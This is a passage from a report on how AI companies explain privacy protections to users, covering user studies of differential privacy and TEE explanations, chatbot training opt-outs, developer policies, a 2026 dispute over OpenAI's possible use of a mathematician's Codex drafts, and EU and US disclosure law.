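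People make a similar mistake about protected hardware. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira et al., 2026) tested explanations of TEEs on 966 Americans, who imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device. In the first of two surveys, participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about what a TEE does but only 71.5% of those about what it doesn't do. While 87% knew that the project team could access their data, only 57% realized that the team could steal it for personal gain.

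The questions about limits may have been harder because participants had to infer the answers. The most effective explanations avoided jargon and named a specific threat. People who read that a TEE protects data from malicious software on the same computer were much more likely to answer a question about such software correctly. By the same logic, an operator whose staff can still read some prompts should say so directly.

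### One guarantee in three forms

Another mistake is to treat the name of a technique as a guarantee. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that differential privacy can mean anything from perfect privacy to none, depending on the privacy parameter ε. Developers can publish ε, but that helps only readers who can interpret it.

Before studying the registry, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested ways to explain ε to 963 Americans. Participants imagined working in a team of five with a manager who might retaliate against criticism. The company asks everyone whether they feel adequately supported. The participant wants to answer no, and the manager already knows that the other four will answer yes. The company adds noise to the number of noes and sends the manager the result. Here is the guarantee for ε = 0.5 in three forms:

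| Form | If you answer yes | If you answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | P(any report) ≤ 1.65 × its probability if you answer no | P(any report) ≤ 1.65 × its probability if you answer yes |
| Odds | 39 of 100 possible reports will lead your manager to believe you answered no | 61 of 100 possible reports will lead your manager to believe you answered no |
| Sample outputs | Your manager might receive 0.8, −2.4, 0.5, 4.7 or −2.7 | Your manager might receive 2.2, 1.5, −2.2, −3.8 or 0.8 |

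The 1.65 in the formula is e^0.5. The researchers calculated the odds by assuming the manager guesses "no" whenever the reported number is above 0.5, halfway between the possible true counts of 0 and 1. With the kind of noise they used, a true count of 0 is reported as above 0.5 with probability ½ × e^(−0.5/2), or 39%.

Participants saw the odds in words, the odds with a picture of 100 icons, or the sample outputs, for an ε of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4. The experiment didn't test the formula. One comparison group was told there was no privacy protection, and another read a general description of DP without ε. In the next table, a value of 2 means the odds of a better answer, or of sharing, were twice as high as in the comparison group.

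| Explanation | Comprehension, compared with sample outputs | Feeling of having enough information, compared with the general description | Willingness to share, compared with the general description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Odds with icons | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Sample outputs | 1 | No clear difference | Almost 4 |

Of the explanations, people understood the odds with icons best. Both versions of the odds made people more confident in their decision than the sample outputs did, but not clearly more confident than the general description did. The sample outputs, which people understood worst, made them the most willing to share.

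People shown the sample outputs understood even less than people told that there was no protection. The particular samples may partly explain this. In the example above, the five numbers for a yes average 0.18 and the five for a no average −0.3, so a careful reader could conclude that answering no makes the manager less suspicious. Five random numbers are too few to show a difference this small.

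### "Not used for training"

Chatbot users can also confuse training with storage. Turning off training keeps a conversation out of the next model's training data but doesn't stop the operator from storing it.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) observed people using a chatbot with a panel of privacy controls. Several turned off training, and some of them considered this an easy way to protect their information from future uses, although it prevents only one such use. Another participant planned to turn training off but changed their mind after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's. They may have had good reasons, but the case suggests that how a setting is described can matter as much as whether it is offered.

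The names of settings don't always help users understand what they control. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), users complain that training is typically on by default and that the controls are confusing. One noticed that a ChatGPT setting once called "chat history and model training" now says only "improve the model for everyone". The new name describes a benefit without mentioning storage or training, which the old name had lumped together.

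Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support to rate privacy controls. The researchers had found nine kinds of control in an audit of 87 chatbots, and each participant rated four of them, comparing having each control with not having it. Options to delete data had the largest positive effect, ahead of training opt-outs and on-device processing, which participants had trouble understanding.

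These ratings don't match the strength of the protection. Processing a prompt on the user's device can keep it from the operator entirely, whereas deletion happens after the operator has received it. The study described deleting a conversation as removing it "from account history", so it is unclear what happens to other copies. Participants also questioned whether deletion would remove everything the operator had inferred about them. The study excluded people who failed two or more checks of their understanding of the controls, so ordinary users may understand them less well.

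Some people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted clearer information about storage, retention and sharing with other companies. A setting could provide much of this in a few words: "We won't train on this conversation. We will store it for 30 days, and our staff may read it if our software flags it."

### Informing people or reassuring them

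If a disclosure informs people, weaker protection should make them more cautious. Nanayakkara and colleagues found this effect with the explanations of ε. People were less willing to share data as ε rose, and the estimated odds of sharing at ε = 4 were a little under half those at ε = 0.1. A description that leaves out ε can't have this effect, since it reads the same for strong and weak protection.

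But the sample outputs also show that a disclosure can persuade people without informing them. Users understood this version least but were most likely to agree to share, so a company that judged its privacy notice by how many users agreed would have chosen it.

Explanations of trusted execution environments (TEEs) reassured people about the hardware, but none in either of McCall and colleagues' surveys clearly affected willingness to use the product. In the second survey, 80% of those who received some explanation said the TEE made them feel their data was at least somewhat safe, compared with 52% of those who were told only that there was one. Many participants worried about things a TEE can't prevent, such as the company selling their data, and it is reasonable for an explanation of the hardware not to change their minds about that. The name also put some people off. One participant doubted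 that their information would be secure, "especially with the words 'trusted environment'".

### Labels, layered notices, experts and defaults

Short labels suit readers who won't study a long policy. The TEE surveys support stating the most important facts outright, and *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023) likewise recommends explaining in concrete terms what DP means for people. But Dibia and colleagues cite research showing that Apple's privacy labels for apps can be hard to find and sometimes misleading. They also cite a study in which comparing DP to blurring a photo helped people understand it but could create new misunderstandings.

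**Layered notices** put the main points first and the details behind a link. McCall and colleagues tested something similar by giving some participants a list of questions and answers about TEEs. One group had to spend at least a minute on the list, and another could choose whether to open it, which 77% did. Both groups did much better on the two questions that the list answered directly.

People who had the list may have done worse on questions about what a TEE can't do. They scored lower in 32 of 40 comparisons across five questions, four scenarios and both ways of presenting the list. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce, but the consistent direction suggests that extra detail about how a technique works may make it seem more powerful than it is. The limits therefore belong in the first layer, where everyone will see them.

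**Expert intermediaries** could check what users can't. McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about TEEs are best left to experts, and Dibia and colleagues designed their label for technical readers because experts doubted that the public could interpret the parameters. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither group tested whether people do better when they rely on an expert's judgment. Even if an expert confirms that an attestation is sound, employees still have to decide for themselves whether it matters that their employer can read their prompts.

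Safe defaults protect people who never read the notice. None of these studies compared one default with another, so the evidence for safe defaults is indirect. It is mainly complaints about settings that users have to find and turn off, and requests for automatic deletion. Kwesi and colleagues also found that participants recognized an extra login step would protect them, but the step made them less willing to use the chatbot when they were upset. A default that requires no effort avoids this problem.

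Defaults that protect privacy also have drawbacks. Some participants in the study with the privacy panel kept the chatbot's memory on because it saved them from repeating themselves, and deleting every conversation immediately would make misuse harder to detect. Turning training off by default is easier to justify because users would notice little difference, although the developer loses data. Where people's preferences differ, the operator can ask everyone to choose, as Apple does with recordings from the new Siri, as long as the question includes an explanation of what happens to the data.

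### From surveys to AI services

People probably overestimate protection in AI services too. Studies of both differential privacy and trusted execution environments found this tendency, and McCall and colleagues found that participants were similarly willing to use a product whether or not the scenario involved AI.

It is less certain that odds would explain privacy as well for language models. In the workplace survey, one person wanted to learn one yes-or-no answer from one report. A language model is trained on billions of passages, and the odds depend on what an attacker is looking for. At ε = 2, a phone number in a single passage stays very hard to guess, but someone who suspects that the passage was in the training data could still become much more certain. A developer could truthfully publish only the first, more comforting statement. The developer would also have to explain that the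 guarantee covers one passage, whereas each person in the survey gave only one answer.

The employee could also use the odds to decide whether to answer honestly. Someone whose address was on a web page in the pretraining data never got to decide, so the odds describe a risk they already face. Chatbot users can choose what to type, but DP training doesn't protect prompts, so the studies of chatbot settings are more relevant to that choice than the studies of ε.

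The participants in the experiments on differential privacy and trusted execution environments were American online workers, who tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and they answered questions about hypothetical decisions. Someone who urgently needs an insurance appeal will probably read a notice less carefully than someone paid to read it.

Developers can test their own notices cheaply. McCall and colleagues paid the roughly 500 participants in their second survey $2.75 each, or about $1,400 in total. For a similar amount, a developer could show people the short statement for VaultGemma and ask whether the company running the app can read what they type.

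## What developers disclose and what the law requires

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclose somewhere that they may train models on consumers' conversations. None of them has published a differential privacy guarantee for the model behind its main chatbot, and neither European nor American law requires them to.

### Privacy policies and model documentation

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, compares the policies of six US developers as of May 2025 and accounts for a later change at Anthropic. The researchers had to read 28 documents, six from OpenAI, because the main privacy policies left out much of what the companies do with chats. All six developers appeared to train on chats by default. This was still the default for most major chatbots in September 2026, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026).

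| Company and date of the policy | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Opt-out | De-identification before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, for new conversations | OpenAI may de-identify data and promises not to reverse this unless the law requires it |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Anthropic may train on de-identified data |
| Google, May 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No stated commitment |
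| Meta, May 2025 | Yes | No clear route | No stated commitment |

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) doesn't explain how the company de-identifies data and doesn't mention DP. Users can opt out of having their content train models. In a separate paragraph, OpenAI says it de-identifies personal data and uses the result to improve its services, but it doesn't mention an opt-out there, so readers can't tell whether the opt-out covers that use. Deleting a conversation also doesn't stop OpenAI from using the text if the user had allowed training and OpenAI has already de-identified it.

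OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes limits on opting out of training that are easy to miss. Opting out doesn't cover earlier conversations. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has its own setting for training on full environments, and opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change it.

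Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had opted in. It now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. King and colleagues' findings on Google conflict, since their table lists an opt-out but their text describes no clear way to opt out. Google warns users not to type anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

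Of the six developers, only Microsoft listed in its policies the kinds of detail it removes from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI describes similar steps in its overview of privacy measures, but not in its privacy policy.

The documents that developers publish with their models are no more precise. For models released in 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions filters that reduce personal information, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 lists training data from users who opted in. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists training data from users of Google's products, and Meta's for Llama 4 lists public Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. None of these documents reports how much personal information the filters missed or gives an ε.

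### Mentioning DP without the numbers

Google and Meta have already shown they can publish DP parameters by doing so in other cases. Ted lists the Gboard models and a Facebook dataset about the web pages people share. For each type of action, such as viewing a link, the dataset's guarantee for 99% of users is ε = 0.41 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

Ted keeps a separate list of about 15 projects that mention DP but leave out essential details. One is a Google safety classifier that checks the output of a language model on phones. Google says it trained the classifier on synthetic data made with DP, but gives no parameters. Brave has published the code for its usage statistics, so an expert could in principle work out the privacy guarantee, but the company doesn't summarize it anywhere.

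The most common omission is the unit of privacy. In a post about a feature that suggests replies to messages, Microsoft gave ε = 4 without saying what the ε covers. If it covered one message, it would give someone who wrote 1,000 messages no meaningful protection. Another Microsoft post suggests that ε = 4 is the company's standard for everything from one user over six months, which is a far stronger promise.

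Full disclosure also lets outsiders catch mistakes. A paper on an energy-data project for the company OhmConnect reported an ε of 0.843, which the developers calculated by multiplying an initial ε of 6.8 by the share of records they sampled, 0.124. Because the paper also gave those two inputs, Ted could apply the correct formula for sampling, which is also used for DP-SGD's random batches, and got 4.72.

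Neither of Ted's lists includes a chatbot model from any of the four companies. The lists are incomplete, as he warns in the post, and many of the projects they cover are unrelated to AI.

### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

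Companies withdrew less information than the fall in the average suggests. The 2025 edition used new indicators, added companies, and relied on the researchers' own searches for six companies that didn't submit a report, including Anthropic. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model, and in 2025 it didn't.

Training data and how people use models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. This may be partly because business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers.

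A total score can hide the item that matters to a particular user. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, and more besides, but one of the two it left out was its policy on keeping and deleting data, which someone about to type in a diagnosis would want to know. The Index also measures disclosure, not protection, so a company could gain points by clearly describing weak protection. Its scores are becoming dated, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 as the models it scored for these four companies.

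### The Navier–Stokes dispute

General disclosures like these help little when someone wants to know what happened to one particular set of conversations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had that problem in September 2026. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had worked for almost a year on equations for the motion of fluids, and had put their drafts into Codex throughout. The main dates come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Smithsonian Magazine, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about the announcement:

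- August 15: Buckmaster and Alpöge had their breakthrough.
- August 28: OpenAI began training a new internal model.
- September 1: OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones.
- September 5: OpenAI's agents finished a proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.
- September 8: OpenAI announced the proof.
- September 9: OpenAI issued a stronger denial that Buckmaster's prompts had played any part.

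Buckmaster had asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. They replied that the model hadn't looked up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI chose its direction after learning about the pair's work, but doesn't claim that OpenAI used their data, and wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

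The pair's work could have influenced OpenAI in three ways. First, a competitor can learn from a rumor that a problem is solvable, and OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor prompted its effort. Second, OpenAI's staff or agents could have read the drafts. OpenAI denies this, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, The Next Web reported. Third, the model could have learned from the drafts in training. On September 8, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's usage was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

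These statements are compatible. An employee can truthfully say that nobody opened Buckmaster's drafts even if a training program processed them. "No specific user data was accessed" covers access by people and agents, but Buckmaster had also asked about training.

The next day, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the past two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period includes the breakthrough, so if the statement is accurate, it removes the most serious concern. But it doesn't cover the earlier months of the project, or Alpöge, who had also worked on the drafts. It is also unclear what OpenAI knew on September 9 that it hadn't known the day before. Perhaps it had learned that the newest user data in the model was more than two months old. OpenAI's announcement gives the date training began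 but not the date of the newest data.

Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the matter, because two proofs can resemble each other when both build on the same published work, and a model can learn from a draft and still write a very different proof. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly, and that its result on a simpler problem, the Euler equations, involves no outside force on the fluid, whereas the pair's does. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does use an outside force, but OpenAI says it gave every official version of the problem to some group of agents, so they could have arrived at the version with an outside force without the drafts.

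Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had already run into the same ambiguity, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that its AI had constructed the first non-sofic group, which group theorists had long sought. Thom had spent months on related questions in ChatGPT, and asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. A researcher replied in one line that this did not happen. Thom now calls the answer dishonest because it seems to address only direct access. Thom had turned off training on June 29, but under OpenAI's rules that doesn't cover earlier chats. Like Buckmaster, Thom doesn't claim to have proof, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

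### What would have settled it

OpenAI could most easily have answered by publishing the date of the newest user conversation in the model's training data, which Buckmaster could have compared with the dates of the drafts. It could also have stated whether the account had training turned on, which its announcement doesn't mention. If training had been off from the start and Buckmaster had given no feedback on any answer, the drafts should never have been eligible for training.

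Checking for drafts that predate the newest training data would require searching the training set. De-identification makes this harder because OpenAI can no longer look up text by account. But Buckmaster still has the drafts, so an independent examiner could search for their distinctive passages. A match would prove that the drafts were in the training data. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI could have trained on paraphrases or on practice problems derived from users' conversations.

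Membership inference wouldn't have helped much, because it works poorly on large models. Differential privacy would have limited the drafts' influence but wouldn't have answered the question. If OpenAI had trained the model with ε = 1 for all of a user's data, and the model would have had a 10% chance of finding the proof without Buckmaster's drafts, the drafts could have raised that chance to at most 27%, ignoring δ. If Alpöge had put the same drafts into a second account, the limit would have been 74%.

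The surest protection would have been to keep the drafts out of OpenAI's storage, for instance by running a model on the mathematicians' own computer or in a TEE whose published code saves nothing. A business account would have excluded the drafts from training by default, but Buckmaster would still have had to trust OpenAI to follow its own rule, and neither approach would have stopped the rumor.

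Willison asks what companies mean when they say they use data "to improve model performance". An OpenAI employee once assured him that the company works hard to stop models from repeating one user's secrets to another, but wouldn't describe how. A mathematician deciding whether to upload a draft needs to know how the company does this more than they need the assurance.

### Which laws require what

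The law doesn't fill this gap. The table shows whether each of the main rules in force in December 2026 requires developers to name their privacy techniques or publish the parameters.

| Rule | Must the developer name its privacy techniques? | Must it publish parameters such as ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | No | No |
| European Data Protection Board, Opinion 28/2024 | To regulators, if it claims that its model is anonymous | No, though regulators may want measurements |
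| EU AI Act, public summary of training content | Only in general terms, for certain kinds of filtering | No |
| California's AB 2013 | It must disclose whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why | No |
| US law against deceptive practices | No, but what it claims must be true | No |

The GDPR requires a company that collects personal data from users to tell them why it collects the data, on what legal basis, who receives it, how long the company keeps it (or how it decides that), and what rights they have. OpenAI's European policy, for example, gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training on conversations. A developer that takes personal data from web pages must give similar information to the people on those pages, but it can publish a general notice instead if contacting them all would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR also requires appropriate security and mentions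 encryption as an example, but it doesn't require the company to describe its security to the public. Two developers could therefore publish identical notices even if one trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 and the other trained without it.

**Opinion 28/2024.** The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a finished model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained when they should accept this. Both of the following must be very unlikely, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

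1. Somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training data from the model.
2. Somebody obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The Board said that models are not automatically anonymous and told regulators to judge each one separately. They can look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as DP, how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and extraction, and what records the developer kept. If the records don't show that the developer took effective steps, regulators can conclude that it has failed to demonstrate anonymity.

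The opinion sets no maximum ε and no minimum number of tests. A guarantee like VaultGemma's would be good evidence of anonymity for details that occur in one training sequence, but not for those on dozens of web pages. Even if regulators accepted that a model was anonymous, the GDPR would still apply to the prompts users send.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027. They must list the main sources of data, including the most heavily used web domains, and give the date of the newest data. They must also state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other services. They have to describe in general terms how they respected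 copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but the template doesn't cover differential privacy or how they de-identified conversations.

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether the data contain personal information, when they were collected, and whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them. "We filtered the data to remove personal details" would probably satisfy the last requirement, even if the filter missed half of those details. DP-SGD changes the training process rather than the dataset, so a developer arguably doesn't have to mention it.

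AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information, but it uses the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition, which excludes most publicly available information. A developer might therefore be able to answer no even if its web data contains thousands of home addresses. King and colleagues expect AB 2013 to have little effect because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

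Either document could have given Buckmaster a date to compare with the drafts, but both duties apply to models that a developer offers to others, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model it hadn't released.

### How a privacy claim becomes deceptive

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much of users' privacy protection depends on whether companies keep their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

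"We take your privacy seriously" is too vague to be false, but a vague claim becomes risky when it leads people to expect something specific. Suppose an operator promises to "anonymize" conversations before training but removes only the account number. Chats about a town's only veterinarian would still identify her, and the FTC could argue that reasonable users had expected otherwise. It could make a similar argument against a developer that advertises differential privacy without disclosing that its ε is 500, because a literally true statement can mislead by omission.

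A true claim can also become false when the system it describes changes. Suppose an operator promises in January to delete chats within 30 days, and in June its engineers add a backup system that keeps copies for 90 days. The promise is now false, and the lawyers who wrote it may not know about the backup.

In its case against Everalbum, a company with a photo-storage app, the FTC alleged that the company had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. This was true only for users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the EU. For everyone else, the feature was on by default, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used millions of face images from users' photos to develop its own face-recognition technology. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but allegedly kept them indefinitely.

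The settlement, which became final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos or videos. The same remedy would be enormously expensive for the developer of a large language model. King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC required companies to delete both data and algorithms, but as of 2025 they knew of no FTC privacy action against a large language model developer.

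Like Everalbum, chatbot operators have different rules for different users. By default, OpenAI trains on data from personal accounts but not on data from business customers. An operator that writes "We don't train on your data" on a page both groups read needs to say which group it means.

### Announcing a change

OpenAI's European privacy policy says the company will announce changes by posting a dated new version on the same page, unless the law requires another kind of notice. European law often does require one. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must tell people before it starts. Guidelines from the EU's regulators add that companies should bring important changes to people's attention, for example by email, and that simply telling users to check the policy from time to time is unfair.

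American law depends more on whether a change to a privacy policy affects data the company already has. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC considered it unfair to apply the new policy to old data without customers' consent. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to let them train on customers' data might be unfair or deceptive.

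When Anthropic changed its policy to allow training on users' chats, it announced the change in August 2025, before it took effect, asked existing users to choose, and applied the new rule only to new or resumed chats. But the setting that allowed training was already on when users saw the question, so anyone who clicked through without reading agreed to it. Resuming an old chat also made that chat available for training, which a user returning to a year-old conversation about chemotherapy to ask one more question might not have expected.
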